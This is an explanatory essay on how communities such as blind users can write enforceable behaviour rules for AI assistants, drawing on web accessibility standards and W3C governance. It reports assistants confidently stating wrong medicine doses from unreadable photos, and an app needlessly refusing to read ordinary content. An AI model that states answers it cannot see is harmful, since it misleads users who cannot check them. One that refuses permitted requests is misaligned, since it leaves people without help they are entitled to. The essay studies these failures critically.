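# How affected communities can write enforceable behaviour requirements for AI systems: lessons from web accessibility standards

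## What an enforceable behaviour requirement is, and why web accessibility is the precedent

An enforceable behaviour requirement is a written statement of what an AI system must or must not do in a described situation, backed by a test that can show a breach and someone with the power to impose consequences. Few exist yet for AI systems. AI companies mostly write the rules for their own products, run the tests and decide what to do about failures. The people who run into those failures often know what should have happened but have no way to insist on it. Disabled people were in much the same position with websites in the 1990s. Their long campaign helped produce the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a technical standard that many governments now cite in law.

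Suppose a blind person photographs a medicine bottle and asks an AI assistant for the dose. The label reads 100 mg, but the photo is blurred, and the assistant answers "200 mg" without expressing any doubt.

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that describes photos and answers questions about them. They collected two weeks of everyday use from each person in late 2024. Participants asked 156 answerable questions about text or graphics, and 54 of the answers contained false information, including wrong medicine dosages. The app declined another 28, mostly because it classed the content as sensitive. When text was unreadable, it still tended to answer confidently.

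GPT-4o is long out of date, so those counts are better evidence of a kind of failure than of how often today's products fail. But newer models still fail this way. *Know When to Zoom* (2026), a test published in November, includes questions where a full photo had probably lost a detail that close-up tiles of the same photo kept. In about half of these cases, two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Google's Gemini models replied that they could not tell. The Gemini models gave a wrong answer with high stated confidence in 43% and 48% of the cases, the Claude models in 5% and 9%. This wide gap suggests that the behaviour the blind user is asking for is achievable.

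### From a complaint to a requirement

"It guesses" is a fair complaint, but nobody can enforce it. It first has to become a described behaviour in a described situation: when the photo does not show the dose legibly, the assistant must say so and must not state a dose. (A usable wording needs more care than that.)

Then it needs a test, which means someone has to collect photos of labels that competent people agree are unreadable, show them to the assistant, and judge its answers. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that blind people use, shows how a complaint can turn into a test item. Its instructions to the AI model that judges the answers list eleven types of failure, including giving a definite answer when the image is blurry or ambiguous.

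A developer can ignore a bad benchmark score, so the requirement also needs a consequence imposed by somebody else, such as a regulator's order, a court judgment, or a public buyer's refusal to purchase. Some means of enforcement already exist. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, run its own evaluations and request corrections (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). But the Office has no criterion about unreadable medicine labels, and *VIABLE*, which has something close to one, has no power to enforce it.

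### Whose knowledge goes into it

An affected community is a group of people who share a need or a risk that makes a system's behaviour matter to them in a particular way. Blind users of AI assistants are one example. Membership doesn't depend on technical training, so a blind machine-learning engineer belongs to that community too. "Non-expert" here means only a person without training in building or testing AI systems. Most members of most affected communities are non-experts in this sense, but they know a great deal that the experts don't.

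*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a system that turns a photographed prescription into cards that the user can make into reminders. Its designers rank an invented medicine as the worst failure, then a wrong frequency or duration, then a medicine that gets no card. They reason that a user with a missing card still has the paper prescription. This is sensible for sighted users, but a blind user cannot read the paper and so lacks that fallback. Blind users might still choose the same order, since an invented drug is frightening, and the designers acknowledge that the ranking is a design choice not based on a clinical finding. But a blind person involved in the design would have questioned the fallback early on.

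*Sighted by Default* (2025) traces the frustrations of its blind and low-vision participants to the same assumption, that users can check the output by eye. The participants wanted the assistant to disclose its uncertainty, and one warned against AI that guesses at what it cannot see and doesn't tell the user. But one of Gonzalez Penuela's participants asked for best-effort estimates with caveats instead of refusals, and the researchers point out that a refusal can mean a blind person has to show a private letter to a sighted acquaintance. People who live with both undisclosed guesses and refusals are well placed to foresee that a rule that only punished wrong answers would push developers towards refusing more.

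Technical experts, by contrast, know why a model guesses, what a test can measure, and what a fix would cost and break. A requirement needs both kinds of knowledge, and few people have both. Mueller and Yoo (2025) add in *Taking Standards Seriously* that those with the deepest technical expertise often have interests that conflict with the public's, while those best placed to speak for social values tend to lack the technical fluency to write workable rules.

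An affected community is also different from the general public. A panel of 1,000 people that mirrors the population will include about five who share a condition found in one person in 200. The other 995 can outvote them on how much error is tolerable without ever having experienced the problem. Consulting the right people is not enough either. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) counts an AI project as participatory only where a documented mechanism lets affected people, their representatives or frontline workers influence decisions about the system. User testing alone does not qualify. A blind tester who reports a misread label gives the developer data, but to write a requirement, that tester would need a say in whether the error means the product fails.

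### How the web standard is built

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops HTML and other web standards, publishes WCAG. The first version came out in 1999 and the latest, 2.2, in 2023. W3C describes version 3 as an early draft.

WCAG 2 has three layers. The top layer has four principles, which require content to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Robust content works with different browsers and with assistive technology such as screen readers. The principles contain 13 guidelines, which state aims. Each guideline contains success criteria, which are the part that testers check. Version 2.2 has 86 success criteria, each worded so that a page either meets it or does not.

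Every success criterion also carries a level, A, AA or AAA. In the guideline on audio and video, captions on recorded video are a level A criterion, captions on live video are AA, and sign-language interpretation of recorded video is AAA. A page that claims AA must meet every A and AA criterion. So a deaf viewer who finds a recorded lecture without captions can name the criterion that the page breaks, and a tester who has never met that viewer can confirm the failure.

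A company must follow WCAG only where a law or contract requires it. W3C cannot fine anyone, so enforcement comes from governments. Many of the accessibility laws and policies that W3C lists from around the world refer to its standards. For instance, the US rules under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act require federal agencies' websites to meet WCAG 2.0 at level AA. Most websites still fall short of WCAG, but citing it in law gives disabled users a requirement to invoke.

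WCAG already applies partly to AI products, since W3C lists AI web interfaces among the things it covers. A blind user can cite WCAG when a chat window does not work with a screen reader, but it has no criterion for whether the chatbot's answers are true.

### What AI developers publish instead

The closest equivalent to such criteria in AI is the behaviour documents that developers in several countries now publish to describe how their models should act. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing them.

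OpenAI first published its document, the Model Spec, in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some rules are hard limits that neither users nor the businesses building on the model can override, while others are defaults that they can change. Short examples show a compliant answer beside a violation. In October 2026 the company reorganised the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. An assistant that invents a dose does not meet that standard.

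Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. Whichever approach trains better models, rules are more useful to an outsider with a complaint, because it is much easier to show that a model broke a rule than that it lacked a virtue.

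Outsiders can quote a behaviour document when a model departs from it, which helps settle whether the behaviour is a bug or a policy. They can send feedback, and OpenAI reports that many changes to the Spec began that way. They can also study the test scenarios that OpenAI released in March 2026 to track how well its models follow the Spec.

They cannot make the company act. OpenAI says the Spec is a target that its models do not fully meet. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats the conflict as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec, whereas a website owner who fails a WCAG criterion cannot edit WCAG. For example, Mowshowitz's comparison of the two versions shows that in October OpenAI moved its rule on controlling the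 side effects of a model's actions from the level that nobody can override to one that users can. The change may matter little in practice, but users who had relied on the stricter rule had no vote on it.

### How far the comparison holds

The case for learning from WCAG rests on the similarities between web accessibility and AI. In both, thousands of organisations build the products, the people affected by failures are not the ones building them, and many failures recur in a form that someone can describe in advance. OpenAI has also arrived at a drafting rule close to W3C's. It wants a reader to be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that a second reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the requirement. Web accessibility also has more than 25 years of results to learn from, including bad ones, which is far more than anyone has for AI.

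Web pages and AI models still differ in serious ways. A tester who finds captions missing from a web page will usually find the same fault the next day, although some pages change from visitor to visitor. A model's answers vary. The app in the diary study read out one participant's letter, including salary details, but refused to read similar details for another. One participant got past its refusals by accident, through a typing error. A single bad answer therefore proves little, and a requirement for a model has to set a tolerable failure rate over many attempts.

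A website also has a finite number of pages, while people can ask an assistant anything about any photo. The Gemini models that guessed so confidently in *Know When to Zoom* did much better on printed codes too small to read, where they claimed a reading or high confidence at most 14% of the time. The researchers think the format explains much of this, since a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess. A tester who had used only the codes would have thought far better of those models. OpenAI acknowledges that real use has a long tail of situations that no training process can cover. No test set will cover them either.

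When a website changes, anyone can inspect the new page, but a company can also replace the model behind an app without any visible sign. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, objects that when a lab invites auditors in before a release, no outsider can confirm that the public is using the system the auditors examined.

Open-endedness looks like the hardest of these difficulties. Repeated testing can deal with varying answers, though it takes more work, and a law could require companies to identify their versions. But even a tester with full access to a system wouldn't know from that access which situations to try. The affected community can at least supply the ones that matter most to it, which probably include a blurred medicine label.

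### Who wants standards for AI, and who has doubts

Mueller and Yoo make the fullest argument for governing AI through standards, which they define as agreed ways of doing something, usually reached by consensus among companies, academics and civil society groups. They do not claim that standards are ideal, but they judge that standards draw on more expertise, adapt faster and cross borders more easily than existing government regulation. They also concede the main weaknesses: standards do not bind anyone, industry can capture the process, and the people who write them may have no democratic mandate. They believe that good institutional design and government support can contain all three. Web accessibility provides evidence on this, although from a slightly different arrangement, in which a voluntary standard became binding because legislators adopted it.

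Interest in testing and standards for AI has grown during 2026. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relays a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to develop best practice with companies that could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to mandate requirements. Both efforts concern the most capable models and their gravest risks, rather than everyday behaviour such as whether an assistant reads a label honestly.

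Martino Lena doubts that outside enforcement achieves much while providers control the definitions. In this account, the EU's AI Office enforces terms that companies still partly define themselves, such as "safe". Providers also decide when they have tested enough, and nobody requires them to disclose that as a decision. Martino Lena proposes a modest remedy, a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. WCAG went further, because page owners no longer decided what counted as accessible.

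OpenAI has a different reservation. It doubts that explicit rules will ever capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour, and it lists "communicating uncertainty well" among the broader skills that trust will depend on. That is probably right about uncertainty in general. But a tester with a set of blurred photographs can answer the much narrower question of whether an assistant states a dose it cannot read.

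## Who takes part and who decides

A blind person who wants the blurred-label test to become a requirement could answer a developer's survey, comment on a draft standard or join the committee that writes it. People call all three participation, but they differ greatly in what the participant can make others do. The table lists the roles from weakest to strongest.

| Role | What the participant can force | What stays out of reach |
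|---|---|---|
| Survey respondent | Nothing | The organisers choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers |
| Public commenter | A reply with reasons, where the rules promise one | The group can reply and carry on |
| Working-group member | A discussion before the group decides, and usually a vote if it comes to that | The others can outvote or overrule one member |
| Holder of a reserved seat | The same, and nobody can give the seat to someone from outside the community | One seat is still a minority |
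| Holder of a veto | A halt | A veto cannot make anyone adopt a better rule |

People can influence a standard without having the power to decide what it says. A well-argued comment can change it, while even a committee member has no effect if they never speak. But influence depends on the goodwill of the people who decide, and they tend to be less accommodating when a request is expensive.

Committees rarely reserve seats for affected communities, though the one behind a Canadian standard on accessible AI did. The companies that own the models hold most vetoes over AI behaviour.

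### How disability advocates entered web standards

By early 1997 there were several incompatible sets of guidelines for accessible web pages, and all were falling behind the technology. W3C had worked on accessibility since it was founded, thanks largely to Mike Paciello of the Yuri Rubinsky Insight Foundation, a non-profit, but had put little money into the work. On 6 January 1997 Paciello and Tom Kalil, an official at the National Economic Council, held a meeting at the White House to put W3C in charge of the problem.

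W3C's *Briefing Package For Project Web Accessibility Initiative (WAI)* (1997) lists the 18 attendees. Seven were US officials, three worked for W3C, and four came from the technology companies Netscape, Microsoft, NCR and SoftQuad. The other four were two researchers, a broadcaster and Paciello. No one is listed as representing a membership organisation of disabled people, although the list doesn't show which attendees were disabled. A month later W3C was still contacting such organisations, and the few it had reached supported the plan.

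W3C estimated that the project would cost about $1 million a year. Members' dues would cover the core technical staff, but roughly $750,000 a year had to come from outside, mostly for a programme office that would educate web designers and coordinate with governments and disability organisations. Without that money, W3C would stop the project after the launch meeting.

IBM, Lotus, Microsoft, SoftQuad and Riverland Holding sponsored the launch of the Web Accessibility Initiative in April 1997 (W3C, 1997). By October, the US National Science Foundation, the US Department of Education's disability research institute and the European Commission were also funding its programme office (W3C, *World Wide Web Consortium Launches International Program Office for Web Accessibility Initiative*, 1997). The office's first director, Judy Brewer, had run an assistive technology project in Massachusetts.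 Clausing (1997) reported in *Program to Make Web Friendlier to the Disabled* that Brewer used a wheelchair and, before the web, had found graduate research in libraries exhausting.

So the advocates did not have to build an institution or pay for one. A government called the meeting, and several public bodies shared the cost. The arrangement also left the programme partly dependent on companies that it would ask to change their browsers and authoring tools. Outside money still matters, and W3C reports that the Ford Foundation has renewed its support for the Initiative.

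### How the consortium decides

W3C's members are organisations. Each one names a representative to an Advisory Committee, which reviews proposed standards and elects most of the people on W3C's two senior boards. Working groups made up of members' representatives, W3C staff and "invited experts" draft the standards. A group's chair picks the invited experts with the agreement of a W3C staff member. Invited experts need not belong to a member organisation, and disabled people without an employer's backing usually join a group this way.

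The group that writes WCAG had 275 participants representing 64 organisations in April 2026, according to W3C's page *Accessibility Guidelines Working Group*. Seventy of the participants were invited experts. Most of the organisations are companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several firms that sell accessibility testing. A few are non-profits, such as the DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible reading, but none is a national association of blind or deaf people. Many of the company employees may be disabled, and some of the companies may argue hard for disabled users, but these employees are there to represent their employers.

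Groups decide by consensus. W3C's *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023) defines this as support from a substantial number of people, with no sustained objection from anyone. The chair judges whether consensus exists, and can record a decision over dissent once the group has given the dissenters' concerns reasonable consideration, so a single objector cannot veto a decision.

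Voting is a last resort, and each organisation then has at most one vote. The software company SAP has at least eleven people in the WCAG group, who would share a single vote. Invited experts can also vote unless the group's charter rules it out. Under another provision, groups should prefer the proposal that draws the weakest objections over one that a large majority likes but a few people strongly oppose, and this is probably worth more to a small community than a vote.

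A single participant can almost veto a change to the existing WCAG 2. W3C's 2025 *DRAFT Accessibility Guidelines Working Group Charter* provides that the current text stays if participants cannot reach consensus on an issue. This rule protects companies from new requirements as much as it protects disabled users from a weaker standard.

People outside the group can comment on drafts, raise problems on the software site GitHub and join mailing-list discussions. W3C expects a group to answer substantive comments publicly and give reasons. A commenter's dissatisfaction with the answer cannot hold up the work.

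Anyone who still disagrees, member or not, can file a formal objection. W3C staff then investigate and try to broker a solution. If they fail, they must start forming a Council within 90 days of the objection. The Council, made up of the members of the two senior boards, upholds or overrules the objection and publishes its reasons. So a single outsider can force an investigation and a ruling, far more than a chatbot user can force from the chatbot's developer.

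Of the ten formal Councils that W3C lists, only one upheld the objection, in a case about a standard for making devices vibrate. Five overruled the objectors. In three more, everyone eligible to sit adopted the staff's recommendation without a full hearing, and the tenth passed the decision to W3C's chief executive. None of the ten concerned WCAG. The list probably understates what objections achieve, since it leaves out any that staff settled by compromise. In 2006, under an older procedure, advocates for people with cognitive disabilities objected to the draft of WCAG 2.0, and their dispute shows how important a standard's stated scope can be.

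The members choose most of the people who judge an outsider's objection. Only members' representatives can appeal against a Council's decision, and they need support from 5% of the Advisory Committee within a week to force a vote. The rules reserve no seat for disabled people, though they give Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, a seat for life on one of the boards.

In August 2025, W3C revised its process to add a phase for settling problems in a group's charter early, partly so that fewer of them end in formal objections (W3C, 2025). This should help newcomers who follow the early discussions, but it should do little for those who hear about a charter only when it is nearly final.

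### What a seat costs

Under the draft charter, invited experts should give the WCAG group half a working day each week, or about 50 working days over the charter's two-year term. A Google employee does this work on salary. An invited expert has to tell W3C who will pay for their travel and calls, and a volunteer may have nobody to cover these expenses.

An organisation that wants its own place at W3C pays a yearly fee. W3C's *Membership Fees* lists $7,900 for a US non-profit and €59,500 for a large French company, as of April 2026. The lower fee is still a lot for a local disability group. A national association might find it good value, because it could name up to four people from outside its staff to represent it and vote in elections for the boards.

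Language is another barrier. The draft charter advises the group to seek reviews at least three months "before first entering CR". CR means Candidate Recommendation, a late stage in a standard's approval. A newcomer who doesn't know this won't know that the time for easy changes is running out. W3C also works mainly in English. Objecting takes skill too. W3C tells objectors that they must make the case themselves, with evidence, and that a Council will not do the research for someone who writes only that a proposal is "bad for privacy".

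W3C groups must use tools that every participant, including disabled people, can use at no extra charge. Many committees overlook this need. If a new member cannot use a group's software, the group may have to change it or find a workaround.

The guidance site *ecosystem map*, which covers the inclusion of disabled people in standards work, recommends paying disabled participants who have no organisation supporting them, budgeting for interpreters and captions from the start, and pairing newcomers with a mentor. A standards body that funds none of this will hear mainly from people whose employers pay for them to take part. The site also warns against consulting the same few people until they are worn out.

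### What two AI companies asked the public

AI developers have instead tried asking large numbers of ordinary people what they want. The two main experiments each involved about a thousand people.

Anthropic ran the earlier exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had given unusable answers in trials. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

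The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals that they thought training could not deliver, such as having the AI report crimes. This left 275 statements. Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and each statement received a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Multiplying the groups' agreement rates prevents a statement from scoring high with only one group's support. If 95% of group A agree but only half of group B, the score is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48. The researchers selected the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as training instructions.

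The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and it included a principle, missing from Anthropic's, about adapting to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and did equally well in mathematics and language. The experiment shows that public principles can be used in training without an obvious loss of ability. It is weaker evidence that the model behaves as the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model obeyed its constitution.

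In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported adding a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited this research. Anthropic chose which principle to take, and in January 2026 it replaced the whole list of principles with its present constitution. The 1,002 participants had no standing to object to either decision.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their choice, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer. They did not read the Model Spec itself.

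OpenAI compared their views with the Spec by having GPT-5 Thinking use it to rank the same answers. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and on expressing uncertainty, which is encouraging for people who want an assistant to admit when it cannot read a label. Agreement was lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

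The 80% figure needs some care because it measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected that interpretation. A model trained on human preferences will tend to agree with people regardless of what the document requires.

OpenAI's researchers, partly with a model's help, turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company's internal review then adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside. According to LLMBase, a website that summarised the results, one adopted change clarified what political discussion the Spec allows. The company declined to allow more tailored political content, although many participants wanted it, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It deferred a change to allow erotica for consenting adults until it had done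 more research and product work.

Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations and acknowledges that it could be sure only by asking them.

OpenAI continued the research in January 2026, when Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released *CoVal*, a dataset that pairs contested prompts with the criteria people used to judge the answers, so that others can see why a crowd preferred one response. They report that scores built from these criteria predict how people rank answers that were not used to build the scores. This improves on rankings alone, and an affected community could borrow the method. But survey respondents still supply the criteria, and OpenAI's staff still approve the Spec.

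### Ten people in a thousand

A representative sample leaves a small community outvoted, and it also gives a poor measure of what that community wants. If a condition affects 1% of the population, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten people who have it, though by chance it could be four or sixteen. If seven of the ten want an assistant to refuse rather than guess, the true share among everyone with the condition could be from about 35% to 93%. If participants were spread across countries as in OpenAI's study, about three of the ten would live in the United States and the other seven would be scattered among 18 countries. Each person in that study saw at most 20 prompts, so the ten might never have judged the same prompt.

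The scoring method in *Collective Constitutional AI* protects one large opinion group against another, but it can't detect a few people who agree with the rest of their group on most things and differ on the one that affects them. Suppose the two opinion groups have 500 members each and all ten people with the condition fall into group B. If those ten oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 1.00 × 0.98 = 0.98, far above the cut-off.

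A bigger sample makes it easier to measure a small group's views, but the majority can still outvote that group. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in all. That total would include about 150 people with the condition, or 30 per country if the samples were equal in size. Recruiting 150 of them directly would be much cheaper.

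A general sample of people produced the disability principle that Anthropic adopted, so people will sometimes vote for needs they don't share. This is a fair objection to the argument above. However, people who don't share a need can endorse a broad aim such as accessibility but are much less likely to know the details that a testable requirement depends on, such as the fact that a blind user has no way to check a dose against the label.

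The general public also has a legitimate interest in these rules, since a rule for blind users could make an assistant refuse more often for everybody. A survey can reasonably measure how much inconvenience other people would accept, but it is a poor way to work out what the rule should be.

### Why developers keep the final decision

OpenAI gives several reasons for not automatically adopting its participants' preferences. Participants judged each difference in behaviour on its own, without weighing one principle against another. They could not see risks that appear only at scale, such as mass political manipulation, or know whether a model could reliably work out what a user intends. They also disagreed with one another, so no single default would have satisfied them all.

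These are good reasons for a developer to take part in the decision, but weaker reasons for it to decide alone. Most of them describe information that the company has and the participants lack, which the company could share by showing people the trade-off and asking again. OpenAI itself suggests that future studies should allow more context and more time for deliberation.

Its strongest point concerns harm to people who take no part in the decision. A thousand people who want persuasive political messages are not the people those messages will target, so someone has to speak for the targets. But the developer is poorly placed to do this, because it also pays for any fix and bears any lost sales. W3C working groups include companies with the same conflict of interest, but those companies have to argue their case before people they do not employ, and an outsider who loses can demand a ruling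 from somebody else.

### Where a community could start

Joining an existing body is the obvious choice if its subject fits the community's concern. W3C offers published rules, a right to object and a standard that governments already cite. It is also slow, and under the draft charter WCAG 3 is not expected to be finished before late 2027. A community concerned about a chatbot that fails with screen readers should go to W3C, but if the concern is a chatbot that invents drug doses, the community would first have to persuade W3C to take up a new subject.

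A community can also form its own group, recruit the people it thinks matter, and write and test requirements without anyone's permission. It makes every decision itself, including the sometimes painful one about who belongs. It still needs someone else to enforce the requirements, and it has to raise its own money, as W3C did from governments and sponsors in 1997.

Bargaining with a developer is the quickest route when it works, but it requires something the developer wants or fears. When children's advocates in California negotiated with OpenAI, their leverage was a possible ballot measure. Without such leverage, a community has in practice no more influence than a public commenter, even if its meetings with the developer are friendly. It can still ask for smaller commitments that are easy to check, such as written reasons for each refusal, a look at the final wording before publication,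 and notice before the company changes it.

An invitation to take part may be only for show if the organisers can't name a decision that is still open, have already fixed the questions, or offer no pay while everyone else involved draws a salary. These signs are visible before the work begins, but others appear only afterwards. *ecosystem map* advises organisers to state at the outset what can and cannot change, explain why they did not use particular feedback, and give specific examples of what participants changed. OpenAI's study does fairly well by these standards, since the company published its data and limitations and admitted rejecting some proposals. It does badly on the final wording, which participants never had a chance to approve.

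Communities can combine these routes, and it helps to form a small group first because the group can draft a specific proposal. Standards bodies, regulators and developers find a specific proposal easier to respond to than a general complaint, and whoever writes the first draft usually determines what people debate later.

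## Turning people's experience into draft requirements

A group that wants to write the first draft usually starts with stories about things going wrong. Turning those stories into a requirement takes seven steps, illustrated here with the example of the blurred medicine label.

1. Collect incidents. Members record what they asked, what the assistant answered and what they did next.
2. Group them by situation. A guessed dose, a guessed use-by date and a guessed oven setting all belong under "the photo does not show what the user asked about".
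3. Ask what a good response would have been. The assistant might have read out the medicine's name, said that it could not read the dose, and suggested moving the camera.
4. Draft a rule, such as the earlier one against stating a dose that the photo does not show legibly.
5. Try the rule on new cases. Perhaps the number is clear but the unit is not, or the user says that a rough guess would help.
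6. Record disagreements. Some members want a guess with a warning, and others want no guess at all.
7. Confirm the wording. Members who did not draft the rule check that it requires what the group asked for.

None of the projects described below went through all seven steps, but between them researchers have tried most of them.

### Collecting and grouping incidents

A complaint like "It lied about my tablets" is hard to use later because nobody can reproduce the error. A useful record includes the photo or exact question, the exact answer, the date and the product. It also includes what the person was trying to do, since the same wrong answer can be a nuisance to one user and a danger to another.

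Complaints alone miss the people who gave up. The diary study of blind users avoided this by recording everyday use. In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) propose also counting abandonment, opt-outs and repeated corrections as evidence. For software that turns speech into text, they want evaluators to label a wrong word, a changed meaning, a lost mark of respect and a refusal separately. For example, a phrase in Twi, a Ghanaian language, can express admiration but looks like an insult when software renders it literally. Every word in the transcript may be correct, so a group that collected only transcription errors would miss the problem. They have not yet tested this framework.

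They also want the owners of a system to log, rank and fix reported failures. A community can't impose that duty by itself, but it can keep its own log and see which failures come back.

*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group moves from examples to rules. For 15 weeks in early 2024, the researchers observed workshops in which nine mental-health professionals helped OpenAI draft rules for its models. The professionals sorted example questions into categories, argued about when to merge or split them, and then proposed and voted on rules. One said that an error seen "over and over" needed to become a rule. The professionals also lost a lot of time polishing category names, which only need to be good enough to group similar incidents.

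Volunteered incident reports can show that a failure happens and how it affects people, which is enough to start drafting. They do not show how common the failure is. A single incident may justify a rule if the harm is grave.

Whoever chooses the examples influences the rules, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge about their own selection. If a developer supplies the examples, the community should add its own before anyone starts writing rules.

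### Asking what a good response looks like

Most people find it easier to judge an example than to write a rule from nothing. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) built their method on this in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. They held hour-long online workshops with 27 people: ten blind and low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. They wanted participants' experience of particular objects rather than technical training, and each community also had members on the research team.

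The participants considered how AI-generated images should show objects that matter to them, such as a guide cane or a Keralan racing boat. They looked at images or listened to descriptions, and said whether each image could represent the object to the general public, and why. Then they listed the features that mattered most. The researchers separated the features from the reasons and turned the widely agreed features into a rubric, a short list of yes-or-no criteria. Under the rubric, an acceptable guide cane is a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom, not a wooden walking stick.

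Participants' reasons were as useful as their verdicts. Blind participants objected to images of canes that looked like walking sticks because most people who use walking sticks are sighted. A drafter with only the verdicts would know that an image was wrong but not what requirement to write.

For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for a braille notetaker, a device for writing and reading notes by touch, required a display for visual feedback. Newer models may avoid this mistake, but factual knowledge could not settle every criterion, because some depended on what the participants wanted. Braille notetakers come with either braille or ordinary keyboards, and the blind participants wanted images to show the braille kind, partly because this suited their campaigning for accessible technology.

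The researchers checked the finished rubrics by applying them to the workshop images. The results matched the participants' majority view for more than 80% of the images. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because the same judgments had produced the rubrics. A community can get stronger evidence with little extra work by setting aside some of its incidents before drafting and using them only to check the draft.

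### Drafting a rule and trying to break it

Many first drafts only restate a value. Everyone will agree that "the assistant should respect blind users' autonomy", but a developer could cite that requirement to defend the assistant for guessing or for refusing.

In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) show one way to make a value more concrete. They interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who bring together people who have caused harm and people who have suffered it. They then checked their findings with six of them and drew up twelve questions for judging an AI model's output. One question, based on the principle that violence creates more violence, is whether the output avoids words such as "punishment" and "shame". Anyone can check for those words, but a reply could avoid them all and still push someone into a meeting they dread. It's therefore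 worth keeping the principle beside the rule, so that later readers can tell when following the rule doesn't serve the principle. The practitioners were professionals, although they were also the people who would use the system.

Other drafts fit one vivid incident too closely. After a member almost takes a double dose, for example, the group might write a rule about milligrams on medicine boxes, which would not cover a smudged allergy warning on the same box. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool built to catch this kind of mistake. It lets members of an online community write rules for their own chatbot, each with a trigger (when to act) and an action (what to do). The software looks for phrases in a draft that are vague, too narrow or likely to have side effects, then generates messages that expose the problem and shows how the bot would reply. Members vote on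 the replies and edit the rule. After each edit, the software reruns the saved cases to check whether fixing one has broken another.

In a survey of 90 people, most thought that these awkward cases revealed more problems than ordinary test cases did. The researchers then gave the tool to 31 members of six communities on the chat platform Discord. In five days, the members put 69 rules into use and saved 800 cases. Many of the rules were for jokes, greetings and routine information, so the trial gives little evidence of how well the method would work for medicine doses.

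A rule can also help the people who wrote it but harm others. Kuo and colleagues describe Wikipedia volunteers whose bots removed suspected vandalism but unintentionally drove away new contributors. In the *PolicyPad* study, a group of legal professionals wrote that a model should require users to state their jurisdiction before it gives a full answer. This makes sense because the law varies by place, but someone hiding from a violent partner may have good reason not to say where they are. Similarly, a rule that made an assistant demand a sharper photo would be hard on a blind user whose hands shake. Before adopting a rule, the group should ask who else it will affect and try to find a few of them.

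Drafters notice more of these problems when they can see how a model follows a rule. The professionals in the OpenAI workshops had no model that followed their rules, so they could only imagine the effects. Feng and colleagues therefore built PolicyPad, a shared document connected to a model that follows whatever rules the document contains. A group reads realistic conversations, agrees on what a good set of rules looks like, drafts a few rules, regenerates the model's answers and revises the rules.

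They tested it with 22 professionals, ten from mental health and twelve from law, in groups of two to four. Each group also used a simpler version with the same model but no built-in conversations. About 52% of the rules written in the full version contained ideas missing from previously published rules, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, compared with 18% in the simpler version. Two members of the research team made the final judgments about novelty, and at first they agreed only moderately. Professionals from other groups rated the two sets of rules about equally, so the study is evidence that the full version leads to more new ideas, but not that it leads to better rules overall.

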